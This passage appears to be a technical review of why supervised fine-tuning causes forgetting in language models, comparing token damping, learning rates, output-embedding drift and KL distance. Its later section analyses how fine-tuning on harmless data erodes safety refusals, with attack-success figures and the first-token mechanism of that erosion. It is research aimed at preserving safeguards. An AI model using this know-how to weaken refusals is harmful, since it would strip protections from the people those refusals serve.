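Damping reduces how much the model learns from fine-tuning, so it is worthwhile only if low-probability tokens cause much of the forgetting. Other researchers attribute the forgetting to the size of the training steps, a change in how the model reasons, tokens missing from the training data, or the distance between the fine-tuned model and the original. These explanations overlap, and damping could help under some of them, though not always for the reason its proponents give.

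### Step size

Lin and colleagues, who proposed TALR, found that the learning rate mattered more than their own method. They fine-tuned models on MedCalc and on ESCI, a set of shopping searches where the model labels each product an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. On both, a rate of 1e-6 preserved much more general skill than higher rates and usually cost little on the new task. These are the MedCalc results for plain SFT:

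| Model | MedCalc at 1e-6 (%) | MedCalc at 5e-6 (%) | General at 1e-6 (%) | General at 5e-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

On Gemma, the higher learning rate lowered general skill by 41 points and brought no gain. Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting used rates of 5e-6 or 2e-5. Some of the evidence for damping has the same weakness, since the main STM and PSFT comparisons both ran plain SFT at 2e-5.

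The first-order formula for a single training step doesn't explain why low rates help. In that formula, interference and learning are both proportional to the learning rate, so five times as many steps at a fifth of the rate should cause the same forgetting for the same progress. Long steps may cause extra forgetting that the formula doesn't capture, because it becomes less accurate over longer distances. The high-rate runs may also have trained far beyond what the task needed. Each MedCalc run lasted 20 epochs, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc accuracy, so they would have chosen one that was a fraction of a point better no matter how much more the model had forgotten.

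Low rates leave three problems:

- **Some forgetting remains.** Averaging Gemma's fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised its general score at 1e-6 from 67% to 76%, which suggests that SFT had cost about 9 points even at that rate. The same averaging gained less than a point on the two Qwen models.
- **The model may learn less.** Qwen2.5-3B scored 5 points lower on MedCalc at 1e-6 than at 5e-6.
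- **The best rate varies.** When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 395,000 mathematics examples, 5e-6 gave the best compromise and 5e-7 hindered learning.

Chen and colleagues found a worse trade-off when they trained models on correct answers the models had generated before training. Lowering the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5 reduced forgetting, but the models scored lower on the new task than they did at the higher rate, even when trained for ten epochs instead of two. Their low rate was ten times the rate that worked on MedCalc, so the required rate depends on the training setup.

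A low learning rate and damping partly substitute for each other, since TALR and STM both lost much of their lead over plain SFT at low rates. A developer should therefore tune the learning rate before adding a damping rule. But the success of low rates doesn't show that low-probability tokens are harmless, because smaller steps would also limit the damage if those tokens' updates point in a harmful direction.

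### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

The higher learning rates did much less harm on multiple-choice tests than on tests that require longer answers. Experiments from May 2026 found a similar pattern. The researchers used LoRA to train "student" models on a "teacher" model's answers to general chat requests, then tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on IFEval. Several did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, and the losses were largest on the hardest questions.

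The researchers attribute the loss of skill to the student picking up the teacher's way of reasoning and using it badly. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama 8B. The same loss of skill occurred even when the researchers removed mathematics problems from the training data. Imitating a weaker model can't be the whole cause, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger.

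The best evidence for this explanation is how easily the lost skill came back. The researchers fine-tuned the damaged student on a small number of chat answers it had written before it was trained on the teacher's. This usually restored most of its performance, although the answers were unrelated to the benchmarks. Starting a reply with some of the original model's text also helped. If SFT had erased the ability to do mathematics, neither remedy should have worked so quickly. Full fine-tuning gave similar results for Qwen models, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered less completely.

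Another experiment trained a student on equal parts of its own answers and the teacher's, with a label in the prompt showing whose answer it was. The student lost skill only when the prompt had the teacher's label, whereas general damage to shared weights should have appeared under both labels. However, half the training examples preserved the student's own behaviour under its own label, which weakens this evidence against general damage.

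### Is average perplexity a fair test?

The same researchers tested whether improbable text caused the forgetting. The perplexity of the teacher's answers, measured under the student, correlated only weakly with the loss of skill. They also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had generated. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

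This is good evidence that high perplexity alone isn't to blame, but a poor test of the claim about individual tokens. Suppose the next token is a random digit, and a model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 10, and STM would mask every digit. If the next digit is 7, training pushes the logit for 7 up with strength 0.9 and each of the others down with strength 0.1. Over ten such positions where each digit occurs once, each digit's logit gets one upward push of 0.9 and nine downward pushes of 0.1, which add up to zero. The updates largely cancel because the model already has the right distribution.

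Now suppose every training answer has 100 tokens. The first is always "That", which the model assigns a probability of 0.02, and the other 99 each have a probability of 0.98. The average perplexity is only 1.06, but "That" pushes the model in the same direction in every example. If consistent conflicts cause the harm, average perplexity ranks these two datasets in the wrong order.

The number lists are evidence against the assumption behind a simple probability threshold, that all improbable tokens are harmful. They are much weaker evidence against Diao and colleagues, who blame only the improbable tokens at positions where the model is confident. The lists also differ from chat because they contain almost no prose, so they give the model no new style to imitate. A fairer test would count the improbable tokens at confident positions in each teacher's answers, check whether that count predicts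 the loss of skill, and then repeat the training with those tokens masked.

Damping may work because it keeps the model from learning an unfamiliar style. The words that mark a new style are often improbable at first, so a mask would exclude them from training. PSFT mostly clipped words of this kind. If this explanation is right, a developer could also run ordinary SFT on all the training tokens and then repair the model with a few of its own earlier answers. The May experiments don't show whether such a repair would preserve a newly learned skill, because the students trained on general chat rather than a specific task.

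### Tokens absent from the training data

SFT also affects tokens that never appear in the examples. Each update pushes down every token except the target, and these tokens are never the target, so training only pushes them down.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that this can cause much of the forgetting. The last layer of a language model holds a vector for each vocabulary item, called its output embedding. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying that vector, w(v), by h, an internal representation of the text so far. The gradient of the loss with respect to the vector is

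- (p − 1)h, for the target token
- P(v)h, for every other token

An absent token usually has a tiny gradient because P(v) is tiny. But under Adam, a small gradient that keeps the same sign produces nearly as large a step as a big one, so the token's vector drifts steadily.

In the main experiments, Han and colleagues continued the pre-training of models with 160 million to 12 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured forgetting as the rise in average loss on English text and code. To find its source, they froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the internal layers, again those with the smallest gradients, removed 0.4 to 12.3% in those five settings.

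Forgetting was also greater when the new data shared less vocabulary with the old text. For Pythia-1.4B, 34% of the tokens in the old text were rare or absent in the new mathematics data, and the loss on old text rose by 0.06. The figures were 56% and 0.08 for the new code, and 63% and 0.51 for the new Korean text.

### Changing one optimiser setting

The remedy is to raise ε, the constant in the denominator of Adam's step, for the output embeddings only. Suppose the typical gradient for a weight is 10⁻⁷. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by

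10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸) = 91%

of a full step. If ε is 10⁻⁴, it moves by only 0.1% of one. This change removed 39.4 to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings. Han and colleagues left the eighth, Pythia-160M, out of that range because its training collapsed at the learning rate that their procedure selected. The lower end of the range is also uncertain. The figure for Pythia-410M was 43.8% with three random seeds but 32.7% with six, and with six the model also learned 7% less of the new material.

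Most of these runs trained on plain text in a new language, which is very different from the SFT experiments with damping. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned models on instruction data in English (Alpaca) and Korean (KoAlpaca). Each cell gives the reduction in forgetting for English and then Korean, in per cent:

| Change to training | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ε for output embeddings | 14.6 / 29.8 | 5.6 / 33.1 | 6.0 / 43.3 |
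| Freezing the attention layers | 16.0 / 42.7 | 7.0 / 30.2 | 17.2 / 15.5 |
| Freezing the feed-forward layers | 27.9 / 8.2 | 39.7 / 47.8 | 44.8 / 26.1 |

With English instructions, the new setting removed at most 15% of the forgetting. The feed-forward layers accounted for a larger share, but freezing them also reduced learning by 4 to 15% on the English data. Absent tokens therefore seem to cause little of the forgetting when the fine-tuning examples use familiar vocabulary, as most of the mathematics and coding data in the damping experiments probably do.

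Changes to the output embeddings are an even less likely cause in the main STM experiments. These used LoRA, which normally leaves the output embeddings frozen, yet plain SFT still caused severe forgetting. When Han and colleagues trained the output embeddings alongside a LoRA correction on Korean text, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82. Raising ε removed 91% of that.

### A model that could not write a name

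MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found the same kind of drift in its M2 models. Users noticed that a model could answer questions about the singer Ma Jiaqi but could not write his given name, which is a single token in its vocabulary. The pre-trained model could write the name. Fewer than five examples in the later training data contained the token. Its output embedding changed greatly during SFT, while its input embedding, which the model uses for reading, barely changed.

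The problem extended well beyond one name. About 4.9% of all output embeddings had turned away from their original direction (a cosine similarity below 0.95), including 29.7% of those for Japanese tokens. MiniMax added about 500 synthetic conversations that asked the model to repeat shuffled lists of tokens, so that every token in the vocabulary was a target at least 20 times. After training with these conversations, no output embedding had a similarity below 0.97. In one test with a Japanese question, the share of answers containing Russian characters fell from 47% to 1%. The share of answers to a Korean request containing Chinese characters fell only from 49% to 38%, and MiniMax suspects that mixed-language training data is the cause.

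Damping is unlikely to prevent this drift. It can shrink the gradients that reach an absent token's output embedding, but Adam rescales the steps to about their original size unless the gradients become about as small as ε. Masking could make the problem worse. If a rare name occurs a few times in the data and the model assigns it a probability of 0.02 each time, those are the only positions where training directly raises its logit. A mask removes those increases and leaves the small decreases from all the other positions. The damping experiments don't report this effect, but developers could check for it by comparing the output embeddings of masked tokens before and after training.

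### Distance from the original model

Reinforcement learning usually causes much less forgetting than SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute this to how far each method moves the model's predictions on the new task. They measure the distance by the KL divergence. For one position it is

KL = Σ P₀(v) log[P₀(v)/P(v)]

where P₀ is the original model's prediction and P the fine-tuned model's. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as the fine-tuned model abandons tokens that the original favoured.

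One test of the idea used a small network that classified images of digits as even or odd by naming a digit. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. A second set of images, of clothing, was used to measure forgetting. Across SFT and reinforcement learning runs, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total change in the weights explained only 34%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained about half. In language models, where KL could only be estimated, it explained 71%.

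An experiment with SFT gives stronger evidence than these correlations. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched the results of reinforcement learning. The predictions the network learned therefore mattered more than the training method.

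Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing one part of reinforcement learning at a time. The table compares SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler method that lacks GRPO's advantage calculation. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on other tasks, in points (a negative drop is an improvement):

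| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
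| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Both methods learn from answers the current model generates, so Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same in a chemistry experiment. Reinforcing the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

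### How damping could reduce the distance

Fitting an improbable token produces a large KL divergence from the original model. If a position has only two options, raising the target's probability from 0.60 to 0.90 gives a KL of 0.31, whereas raising it from 0.02 to 0.90 gives 2.16, seven times as much. If damping lets the probability rise only from 0.02 to 0.10, the KL is 0.05. Damping would then reduce forgetting by avoiding the largest changes to the model's predictions, even if improbable tokens had no other harmful property. But learning a new product name can produce as much KL as learning to start an answer with "That", so KL alone doesn't show which tokens to damp.

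Distance may not explain all of the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong answers leaves answers that follow the fully correct distribution closest to the model's own. (Their proof uses KL with the two models' roles reversed, which predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.) SFT on the remaining answers should therefore cause very little forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers generated before training, the models forgot considerably more than with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

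A likely reason is that SFT on a limited number of answers keeps raising the probability of those particular answers even after the model matches the distribution, which moves the model further than necessary. The default learning rate of 1e-4 may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues also trained on self-generated answers, but at 2e-5, and found little or no forgetting in three of their four main runs.

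KL penalties are another problem for this explanation, because they directly limit the model's distance from the original but have rarely helped much in SFT. Lin and colleagues tried one at three learning rates and got almost the same results as without it. In the PSFT experiments, a KL penalty barely improved instruction following. These penalties may have been too weak to keep the models close to the originals. In Han and colleagues' experiments on Korean text, a KL penalty did preserve old skills, but only by reducing what the model learned. DFT strongly damps improbable tokens, so it should also keep the model closer to the original, but in the experiments by Diao and colleagues it caused more forgetting than plain SFT on two of three models.

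Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a large change on the new task should damage performance on old ones. KL on the new task does not directly measure changes in the model's answers to other prompts. It may predict forgetting only because larger changes in prediction usually require larger changes to shared weights. KL does not measure the direction of those weight changes.

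### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would fine-tune one model on one dataset with plain SFT, with confident conflicts masked, and with an equal number of random tokens masked. Each version would need several learning rates and random seeds. Researchers could then compare forgetting between runs that learned the new task equally well. If step size were the whole cause, the best run of each kind would forget roughly the same amount. The chemistry experiments in *InfoSFT* came closest to this design. The paper's damping rule kept an advantage across learning rates, but the experiments did not include a random mask for comparison.

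Recording the KL between the original and fine-tuned models in the same runs would test whether damping reduces forgetting by keeping the model closer to the original. If it does, damped and undamped runs with the same KL should show the same forgetting. If damped runs show less forgetting at equal KL, training on the masked tokens does harm that the model's distance from the original doesn't explain. Repeating the runs with the output embeddings frozen would test the role of absent tokens, since any remaining benefit of damping could not come from protecting those embeddings.

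Separating the effects of improbable wording and unfamiliar reasoning requires training data that has one without the other. To get improbable wording with the model's own reasoning, researchers could ask a model to answer in an odd voice and then train it on those answers without the request. The May experiments tested this with pirate-style answers, and the models lost little skill except on IFEval, which penalises that style directly. This favours the reasoning explanation, although the researchers did not report how many of the pirate tokens were confident conflicts. To get unfamiliar reasoning in probable wording, a teacher could write many answers to each question, and researchers could keep those to which the student assigned the highest probability. If training on these answers still damaged the student's reasoning, improbable tokens would be an unlikely cause.

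After any of these runs, researchers could test whether the forgetting is reversible. They would briefly train the damped and undamped models on the original model's answers to unrelated questions, then measure the old skills and the new one. If the two models performed equally on both, damping would have mainly prevented a change of style that a developer could reverse afterwards. If the undamped model was still worse at the old skills, its training would have done damage that restoring the old style could not repair.

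## Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can degrade a model's safety behaviour even when the user has no bad intent, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does.

The problem remains in 2026, but its severity varies widely. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes substantially lower refusal rates after fine-tuning on a specialised domain. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found in *Learning to Stay Safe* that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data made replies more harmful in several of 11 categories. In other experiments, harmless data had almost no effect on safety. For example, when Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles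 in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench rose only from 7% to 8%.

### Refusals can erode while other skills survive

Guo and colleagues measured refusals and general skills in the same runs. They fine-tuned two models for five epochs on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, and measured ASR on the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. They compared ordinary full fine-tuning with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), an optimiser that favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Each cell gives ASR and then the MMLU score, in per cent, averaged over two random seeds:

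| Model | Training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | 6.2 / 68.6 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 71.2 / 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASAM | 6.2 / 68.6 | 63.3 / 59.6 | 68.5 / 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6.2 / 68.6 | 2.4 / 68.2 | 44.8 / 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full fine-tuning | 7.3 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 57.9 / 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASAM | 7.3 / 74.3 | 32.7 / 73.3 | 60.3 / 61.9 |
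| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.3 / 74.3 | 4.5 / 74.2 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning damaged Llama so badly that its loss of refusals is hard to separate from its general decline. After 5,000 examples, the model scored 28% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%.

The milder runs are more informative because they show that a model can keep nearly all its general skill and still lose many of its refusals. LoRA training on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by 3 points and raised its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 83.7% to 86.2%, but its ASR rose from 6% to 45%. ASAM training on 100 examples lowered Qwen's MMLU score by one point and raised its ASR from 7% to 33%. A damping rule that preserves mathematics or reading comprehension may therefore do nothing for refusals, and only testing on harmful requests can show whether it does.

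### Why the argument for damping may not carry over

Some low-probability target tokens in a mathematics dataset train the model to set out mathematics differently, and masking those tokens removes that training signal. Harmless data rarely contain harmful requests, so almost no target token directly trains the model to refuse them or to stop refusing them. Refusals change because the same weights produce both refusals and harmless answers. Damping could therefore protect refusals only by reducing how much those shared weights change.

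Guo and colleagues use a standard approximation for the effect of a small drift:

D ≈ ½ Σ λᵢ δᵢ²

D is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' replies to harmful requests, δᵢ is the distance the weights have moved in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature, or how sensitive those replies are to movement in that direction. The most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusals therefore seem to depend on fewer directions, and drift that happens to follow one of them could do a lot of damage.

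Under this formula, damping might help. On the Python exercises, STM made Llama's total weight change about 32 times smaller. If movement in the sensitive directions shrank by the same factor, D would fall by a factor of about 1,000. But damping also changes the mixture of gradients, so the weights could move less overall and still move further in the few directions that matter for refusals.

This could happen, for example, through the first word of a reply. Most harmless examples begin by complying. Suppose a 100-token response opens with "Sure", which the model already gives a probability of 0.95, and the other tokens include 75 at 0.95 and 24 at 0.05. Under plain SFT, "Sure" contributes 0.2% of the sum of 1 − p. After STM masks the 24 improbable tokens, it contributes 1.3%. Adam tends to restore the length of the step, so training could push the model towards "Sure" harder than plain SFT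 would. The effect would fade as the word's probability approached 1.

Damping should have the opposite effect if the examples open in an unfamiliar way. When every answer begins with "That", which has a probability of 0.02, plain SFT changes how the model starts its replies, and a mask prevents most of that change. Whether damping helps or hurts may therefore depend on how familiar the openings are.

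Harmless data can also train the model more directly not to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on helpful answers to harmless prompts that a model tends to refuse can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, whereas ordinary harmless data had a comparatively modest effect. The theoretical case for damping is strongest here. If the model's probability of refusing is 0.95, the first word of the helpful answer is improbable, and STM, DFT and EAFT would all shrink or remove its update. The same rules would hinder a developer who wants to correct needless refusals.

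### The direct test of Selective Token Masking

Wu and colleagues tested refusals after training on the Python exercises in MBPP. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on AdvBench:

| Training | Refused (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.46 | 0.96 |
| Plain SFT | 98.84 | 0.58 |
| STM | 98.65 | 0.76 |

The paper says it used 500 requests, but these percentages fit a total of 520, the number Wang, Hu and colleagues use from the same set. With 520 requests, the refusal counts would be 512, 514 and 513, so the three models would differ by at most two requests. Llama 3 8B refused 97.69% before training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the coding data had very little influence on either model's safety.

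Plain SFT did no damage, so the test can't show whether STM prevents damage. The tested models may also have changed very little. Wu and colleagues say plain SFT had caused huge forgetting on other tasks, but the BWT listed beside the refusal rates is only −1.7% for Gemma and −1.6% for Llama, compared with −38% and −35% in the main runs. The Llama figure matches Llama's result at the lowest learning rate, 1e-7, so the refusal test may have used models trained at low learning rates.

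A model's refusals can also weaken while its measured refusal rate stays close to 100%. Suppose that on some harmful request a model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.999 and "Sure" a probability of 0.001. The gap between their logits is log(0.999/0.001), or 6.9. If fine-tuning shrinks the gap to 1, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.27, but a test that takes the most probable token at each position still records a refusal. A small further change in the next round of fine-tuning might then be enough to make the model comply.

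A limited search found no test of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data with DFT, TALR, EAFT, InfoSFT, PSFT or self-generated data. The closest result for PSFT is that it scored higher than plain SFT on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Most of that lead disappeared when plain SFT used a lower learning rate.

Reinforcement-learning experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that on-policy data helps preserve refusals. Their average for untrained tasks, which includes the two safety sets, barely changed in five of six GRPO runs, so refusals could have fallen substantially in those runs only if other scores rose enough to compensate. Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in other ways too, so this doesn't show that damping improbable tokens would have the same effect. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement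 in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which safety training weakens reasoning, by using safety examples closer to the model's own distribution.

### How refusals fail at the start of a reply

Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for the tokens on which refusals depend. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on replies to harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability rose most in the instruction model. The list includes "cannot" and "assistant", but also ordinary words such as "I", "or" and "but".

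They then changed the logits of these tokens in the base model while it answered harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Adding 5 to each logit lowered ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens gave 35%. Blocking the 50 selected tokens raised ASR to 41.5%. The drop to 0.5% probably overstates the importance of these tokens. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds against an unchanged token by about 148, and doing so at every position could produce nonsense, which a judge would probably count as safe.

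During fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy, the average logits of the selected tokens fell sharply at the first four positions of the reply. A loss of refusals should appear at these positions, since a refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words. A penalty that tied the selected tokens to the original model's predictions greatly reduced the fall.

The measurement doesn't establish that harmless data cause the collapse. The paper's main experiments mix 10% harmful examples into the training data, and it doesn't specify the mixture for this measurement. When Wang, Shi and colleagues trained on news articles alone, plain SFT hardly changed ASR. Logits also matter only relative to one another, so if every logit fell by the same amount, the model's probabilities wouldn't change.

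Guo and colleagues avoid both problems. They fine-tuned on harmless Alpaca examples and, at the first position, subtracted the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens from the highest among a set of refusal tokens. They computed this margin at each layer by applying the model's output layer to the intermediate values. Before fine-tuning, the refusal logits overtook the compliance logits in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal logits still rose through the network, but the compliance logits rose earlier and further, and the margin never became positive.

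The refusals were also easy to restore. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one damaged Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without further training. Ten examples of refusals reduced ASR to 0% in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so in a model trained on 5,000. The models evidently still recognised harmful requests, and much of the damage was to the link between recognising them and beginning a refusal.

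In one experiment, copying the original model's final-layer values into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, but this is weak evidence about which earlier weights caused the change. Only the last normalisation step and the output layer come after those values, so copying them was almost bound to restore the original logits.

Curvature rose 11-fold in part of the last layer for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to this rise. They estimate curvature from squared gradients of the loss on a refusal, and the softmax derivative makes those gradients larger when refusals become less probable. If a refusal token's probability p falls from 0.95 to 0.5, 1 − p grows tenfold and its square a hundredfold. The higher curvature may therefore partly result from the loss of refusals. That wouldn't explain why curvature rose in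 the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones.

### Conflicting gradients and general drift

One explanation for the erosion is that the gradients for the new task oppose those for refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) defends this explanation, reporting a conflict that is clearer when the gradients' cosine similarity is tracked during training. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning on examples whose gradients conflict little with those for refusals should do much less harm.

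Guo and colleagues tested this prediction by choosing 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. They used two ranking methods from earlier studies and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two of which had received extra training in refusals and had an ASR of 0% beforehand. The table gives ASR after full fine-tuning:

| Starting model | Random examples (%) | Least conflict, ranking by He et al. (%) | Least conflict, ranking by Guan et al. (%) |
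|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing examples with little conflict lowered ASR by 9 to 29 points in five comparisons and raised it by 7 in the sixth. Every model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict worsens the erosion but that the general drift from fine-tuning is enough to cause it. They go further in their introduction, calling the damage from the different subsets comparable, which understates a fall in ASR from 83% to 54%.

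The experiment does not rule out conflict that develops later in training. The rankings select examples before fine-tuning, but the angles between gradients change as the weights change. Examples that hardly oppose refusals at the first step might oppose them more by the tenth. This could reconcile the high ASR with the persistent opposition that *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports.

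This result is also weaker evidence about damping than it might seem. He and colleagues rank examples by the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and a gradient from harmful examples, a measure that ignores gradient length. The chosen examples could therefore contain as many improbable tokens as the random ones, and those tokens would produce updates of the usual size. Removing conflicting examples is a different intervention from masking improbable tokens in every example.

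If general drift is the main cause, damping could help by making the weights move less, but so could a lower learning rate. Damping would have an advantage over a lower learning rate only if low-probability tokens eroded refusals more than other tokens did for the same progress on the new task.

### Learning rate, batch size and choice of model

The high learning rate in these experiments may well have contributed to the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues used 5e-5 for full fine-tuning, which is 50 times the rate that preserved general skills in the MedCalc experiments. They don't report runs at lower rates, so their results don't show whether 100 harmless examples would still remove refusals at a lower rate. They describe *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) as attributing much of the instability of refusals to aggressive optimiser settings.

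Batch size matters partly because it determines the number of updates:

updates = examples × epochs / batch size

With 100 examples, five epochs and a batch size of 20, the full fine-tuning runs took 25 updates. The ASAM runs used a batch size of 10 and took 50 updates. The LoRA runs used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 2e-4. The lower ASR with LoRA could therefore be due to fewer trainable weights, the different settings, or both.

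The number of updates alone is a poor predictor of how many refusals are lost. In the news-classification run, Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen on 5,000 examples for three epochs, using LoRA with a learning rate of 3e-5 and a batch size of 2. That is 7,500 updates if they didn't combine batches, yet ASR barely changed. Even a few updates at a low learning rate can weaken refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), 50 updates on Alpaca with LoRA at 1e-5 cut the refusal rate of a specially aligned Gemma 2 9B model from 90% to 10%, although the test was harder because it supplied the first 100 tokens of the reply.

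Models seem to differ in how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens their refusals. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate rose by 39 points for Llama but only 2 for Qwen under the same settings. A damping rule tested only on Qwen with LoRA might therefore appear to protect refusals that would have changed little without it.

Datasets described as harmless also need checking, because Wang, Hu and colleagues report that some of those used in earlier studies contain examples that content moderation flags. If low-probability tokens were common in those examples, masking them could preserve refusals by removing harmful training, and an experimenter would mistake this for protection against the loss of refusals caused by harmless data.

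### An experiment that would settle the question

The test needs a training set that reliably erodes refusals without badly damaging the model's general abilities. The Llama run with LoRA and 5,000 Alpaca examples comes close, because ASR rose to 45% while MMLU fell by only 3 points, but Alpaca covers too many kinds of request for a simple measure of learning. A better choice would be open-ended answers in one specialised field, with a separate test of that field and a moderation filter to remove harmful examples. The first step would be to confirm that plain SFT on these data raises ASR substantially.

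They could then compare these runs, each with several random seeds:

| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT at several learning rates, including very low ones | Whether smaller steps are enough |
| STM, PSFT, DFT and EAFT, also at several rates | Whether any kind of damping preserves refusals |
| A random mask over the same share of tokens as STM | Whether it matters which tokens the mask removes |
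| A mask over the first five tokens of every response | Whether the way examples open causes the erosion |
| A penalty on changes to refusal tokens | Whether protecting refusals directly works better |

The last run could use the method of Wang, Shi and colleagues, which compares the fine-tuned model's predictions for the 50 selected tokens with the original model's. In their harmless news run it gave an ASR of 6% on HarmBench, compared with 8% for plain SFT, but accuracy on the news task was 88.6% instead of 90.9%. The adaptive penalty of Goel and colleagues is a less obvious candidate. It gives the KL penalty a weight of

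β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

where s is the estimated risk of the current batch, from 0 to 1. Harmless examples should have a low s, so they would receive close to the minimum penalty even if they were gradually eroding refusals.

As in a test of forgetting, researchers should compare the attack success rate (ASR) of runs at equal performance on the new task. They could do this by saving many checkpoints from each run and plotting ASR against the score on the new task.

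An evaluation would need more than the attack success rate (ASR). The refusal margin at the first position would show refusals weakening before any reply changed. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether a model still refused harmful ones because it refused too much in general. The evaluation would also need to check for incoherent replies, since a broken model can have a low ASR because it no longer answers anything.

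The number of harmful requests limits how small an effect the test could detect. With n requests, the standard error of an ASR is

√[ASR × (1 − ASR) / n]

For an ASR of 45% measured on 300 requests, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 4 points if their errors are independent, so a single pair of runs could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 8 points. Testing both models on the same requests would usually improve the precision, but variation between training runs would add uncertainty that only repeated seeds could measure.

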